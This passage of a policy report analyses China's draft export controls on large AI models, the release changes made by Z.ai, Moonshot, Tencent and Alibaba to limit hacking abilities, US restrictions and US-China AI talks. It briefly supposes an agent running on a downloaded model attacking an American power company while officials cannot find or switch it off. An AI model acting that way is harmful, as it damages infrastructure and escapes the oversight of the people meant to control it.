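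The ranking condition is the vaguest. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large platforms without naming any, and lists several measures, including overall performance, worldwide usage, training efficiency and safety. Ranking in the top ten on one measure might be enough. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is far below the parameter threshold, but it led OpenRouter's weekly usage ranking in October and could qualify on that basis.

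Besides the weights, the controlled technology would include important intermediate versions saved during training, source code, the model's design, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

#### Whether publishing weights is an export

Under the draft, publishing the weights of a covered model for the first time would count as an export. But the developer would get an automatic licence, and the ministry says the export could go ahead almost as soon as the developer reported it. The controls would not cover weights that are already public.

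The ministry's published answers to questions about the draft distinguish between several ways of giving foreigners access to a covered model:

| Form of access | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The developer's app, website or API | Not an export of the model |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
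| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence |
| New open release of weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Weights already in the public domain | Outside the controls |

Moonshot could thus let a bank in Singapore use a covered model through its API without a licence. It would need a licence to give the bank a private copy of the weights, even if it kept the intellectual property. If it published the same weights for everyone, it would get the licence automatically.

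That treatment is generous to open release, but it leaves the main safety problem unsolved. The ministry has not described any dangerous-capability evaluation that a developer would have to pass to get an automatic licence. Huang's negative list would stop the release of some models that the draft would mostly just record. An exception might be a model covered by the ban on malicious-code technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that these bans depend partly on whether a system is meant for attacking sensitive targets such as critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether they would cover a general model with strong hacking skills.

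The exemption for public weights also gives developers a reason to release models sooner. ChinaTalk points out that a company with a model above the thresholds could keep it outside the controls by publishing its weights before the rules become final. An earlier release normally leaves less time for safety testing.

#### What already applies, and what is still a draft

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including exports already under way at that date. They must report the recipient, the country, the technology and its intended use. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim system, and suggests that the government wants better data before deciding what to license.

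The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, possibly to include open releases. On 22 October, an account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so registration has evidently not stopped large releases.

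The bans and licences were still a proposal when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described them in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final version since the consultation closed.

### Safety or keeping technology at home?

The Commerce Ministry gives safety as a main reason for the controls. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson's warning that AI that writes malicious code could help "non-state actors or malicious entities" attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. The ministry also wants to ban exports of some technology related to pathogens. These parts of the proposal are easy to understand as safety measures because they cover specific dangerous abilities.

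The rules for large models look more like an attempt to protect valuable technology. If the ministry were mainly worried about misuse, it would have reason to control API access, since hackers often use hosted models. It leaves API access alone, which makes sense if it wants to keep the weights and training methods in China. The ranking condition also fits this aim, because a model could need a licence for being among the ten safest in the world. That would be an odd reason to restrict a model on safety grounds, but a good reason to think it valuable.

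The catalogue's history supports this reading. In recent years, China has used it mainly for industries where other countries depend on Chinese technology, such as rare earths and batteries. The government added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its US business was sold. The new registration rule also applies when a foreign company takes control of Chinese technology. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore and whose sale to Meta was reversed after a Chinese security review.

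Open releases would get automatic licences most likely because the government still thinks the benefits of openness outweigh the risks of misuse and of losing technology to other countries. A government that mainly feared misuse would want to check the most capable models before publication, and one that mainly wanted to keep technology at home would not let companies give it away. The ministry can also still protect the training methods and data that developers don't publish.

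The motives for limiting releases may overlap. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees the hacking abilities of Chinese models as "strategic assets" that need tighter control. An official who thinks this way could want to keep such abilities from criminals and from foreign governments for much the same reason.

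### What the developers have changed

Four developers changed how they release models between August and November 2026. Ding and Anderson present the changes as following the government's proposal, but the timing is only partly consistent with that.

#### Z.ai's GLM-5.3

Z.ai acted first, two months before the draft came out. While it held back GLM-5.3's weights in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. It also kept a public ledger of the vulnerabilities but later withdrew it.

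The delay is well documented, and outsiders could confirm when the weights appeared. They can't easily check how thorough the reviews were or how many of the affected organisations fixed their systems in time. Withdrawing the ledger might keep attackers from learning about unrepaired flaws, but it also makes Z.ai's defensive work harder to verify. Anthropic's tests suggest that the released model's safeguards were still weak.

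Z.ai gained some commercial benefit. Warning that a model is unusually good at hacking also advertises its abilities, and customers who wanted the model early had to use a version that Z.ai controlled. But telling other organisations about their security flaws takes work and brings in no obvious revenue, so safety probably explains that step better than commercial benefit does. The company plans a similar delay for GLM-5.4.

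#### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot went further by changing the model itself, removing cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Moonshot says this doubled the failure rate on a hard cyber test from 9.5% to 19%, which means an attacker using the model would still succeed on about four out of five such problems.

No independent evaluator is known to have confirmed these figures. Researchers could run the same test on the released model because its weights are public, but to reproduce the comparison they would also need Moonshot to give them the unrestricted version.

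Moonshot launched the model on 23 October, a week after the Commerce Ministry published its draft. A week is very little time to change the training data and retrain a model of this size, so the company had probably made its decision earlier. It may have expected new rules, since the July talks had been in the news, or reacted to the attention K3's hacking abilities received abroad.

Ordinary commercial motives explain this change less well than they explain a delay, because a lower score on a cyber test is unlikely to attract customers. The company may still have wanted to avoid trouble with Chinese regulators or US sanctions. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though it can't eliminate the risk.

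#### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Ding and Anderson give no test scores and don't explain how Tencent did it, so it is unclear how large the reduction is or how easily users could undo it.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, did give a clear reason at an event in Hong Kong that month, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent also sells cloud services and games and runs WeChat, a messaging app that most people in China use, so it could lose far more from a hacking scandal than it would gain from having the best model for cyberattacks.

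#### Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private is easier to verify than the other limits on releases, but it is the one least clearly motivated by safety. Hosting the model gives Alibaba more control over misuse, but it also forces anyone who wants the company's best model to pay for access.

Alibaba had commercial reasons for keeping model weights closed well before the draft export controls, and had already withheld those of an earlier flagship, Qwen 3 Max. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese press reports from January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, but managers put more emphasis on API income. The draft controls may have strengthened the managers' case, since hosted access would need no licence. Alibaba also plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which will be expensive to train.

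| Developer | Change | Independent check | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights, reviewed security, warned affected organisations | Dates are public; outsiders tested the released model but not the reviews | Safety, with some commercial benefit |
| Moonshot | Removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro | None known | Safety or fear of restrictions |
| Tencent | Reduced Hy4's cyber functions | None known | Safety and reputation |
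| Alibaba | Kept Qwen4-Max's weights private | Anyone can see that the weights are missing | Mainly commerce |

These changes mostly concern hacking. None of the four companies is reported to have removed biological knowledge from these models, although researchers have had much better results with filtering in biology than in hacking. Companies had more immediate reasons to act on hacking, because it had caused public incidents by the autumn of 2026 and the draft controls name it.

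### US restrictions and the distillation dispute

The US government can restrict closed American models more easily than open Chinese ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had Anthropic block foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and later lifted the restriction, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Anthropic could block access because both models ran on servers it controlled.

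No comparable rule covers published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a regulation that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration dropped the regulation two days before it was due to take effect.

Some US analysts want sanctions on Chinese developers, partly over distillation. Lawfare describes a plan by Joe Khawam for sanctions that would tighten in stages, and other proposals would put companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The Lawfare article argues that these measures could backfire, because companies that lose access to foreign resources depend more on the Chinese government and have more reason to follow its priorities.

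Moonshot is among the companies accused of distillation, and it denies the accusation. Outsiders would struggle to settle the dispute from the published weights alone. A US developer's records might show that certain accounts had collected huge numbers of answers from its model, but someone would still have to connect those accounts to Moonshot and show that it had trained on the answers. Even proof of distillation would not show how much distillation had contributed to Kimi K3's performance.

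Sanctions would also do little about copies people have already downloaded, but sanctions and further limits on computing power could make the next Chinese models harder to build. On 16 November the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that might provide large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries. According to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, the rule extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil and covers computing power companies buy through intermediaries.

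### Talks between the US and China

Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September the two countries launched a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. The line is meant for incidents that could threaten national security. For example, if an agent running on a downloaded Chinese model attacked an American power company, officials could use the line to explain that the Chinese government was not behind the attack, but it would not help them find or switch off the agent.

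An agreement on releasing weights would be much harder. The two governments would have to agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to release, how to test for them and who would do the testing. In ChinaTalk's May discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker judged that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda but that officials had not yet made up their minds about it. The Commerce Ministry said in October that China wanted to work with other countries to address the spread of dangerous AI technology and loss of control.

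Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes divided bureaucracies as a further obstacle. It argues that support from the two presidents will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and carry out what the two sides agree. Senior American officials change with each administration, and no Chinese testing institute is known to have the authority to delay a release. Whether the talks have yet dealt with open weights is unconfirmed.
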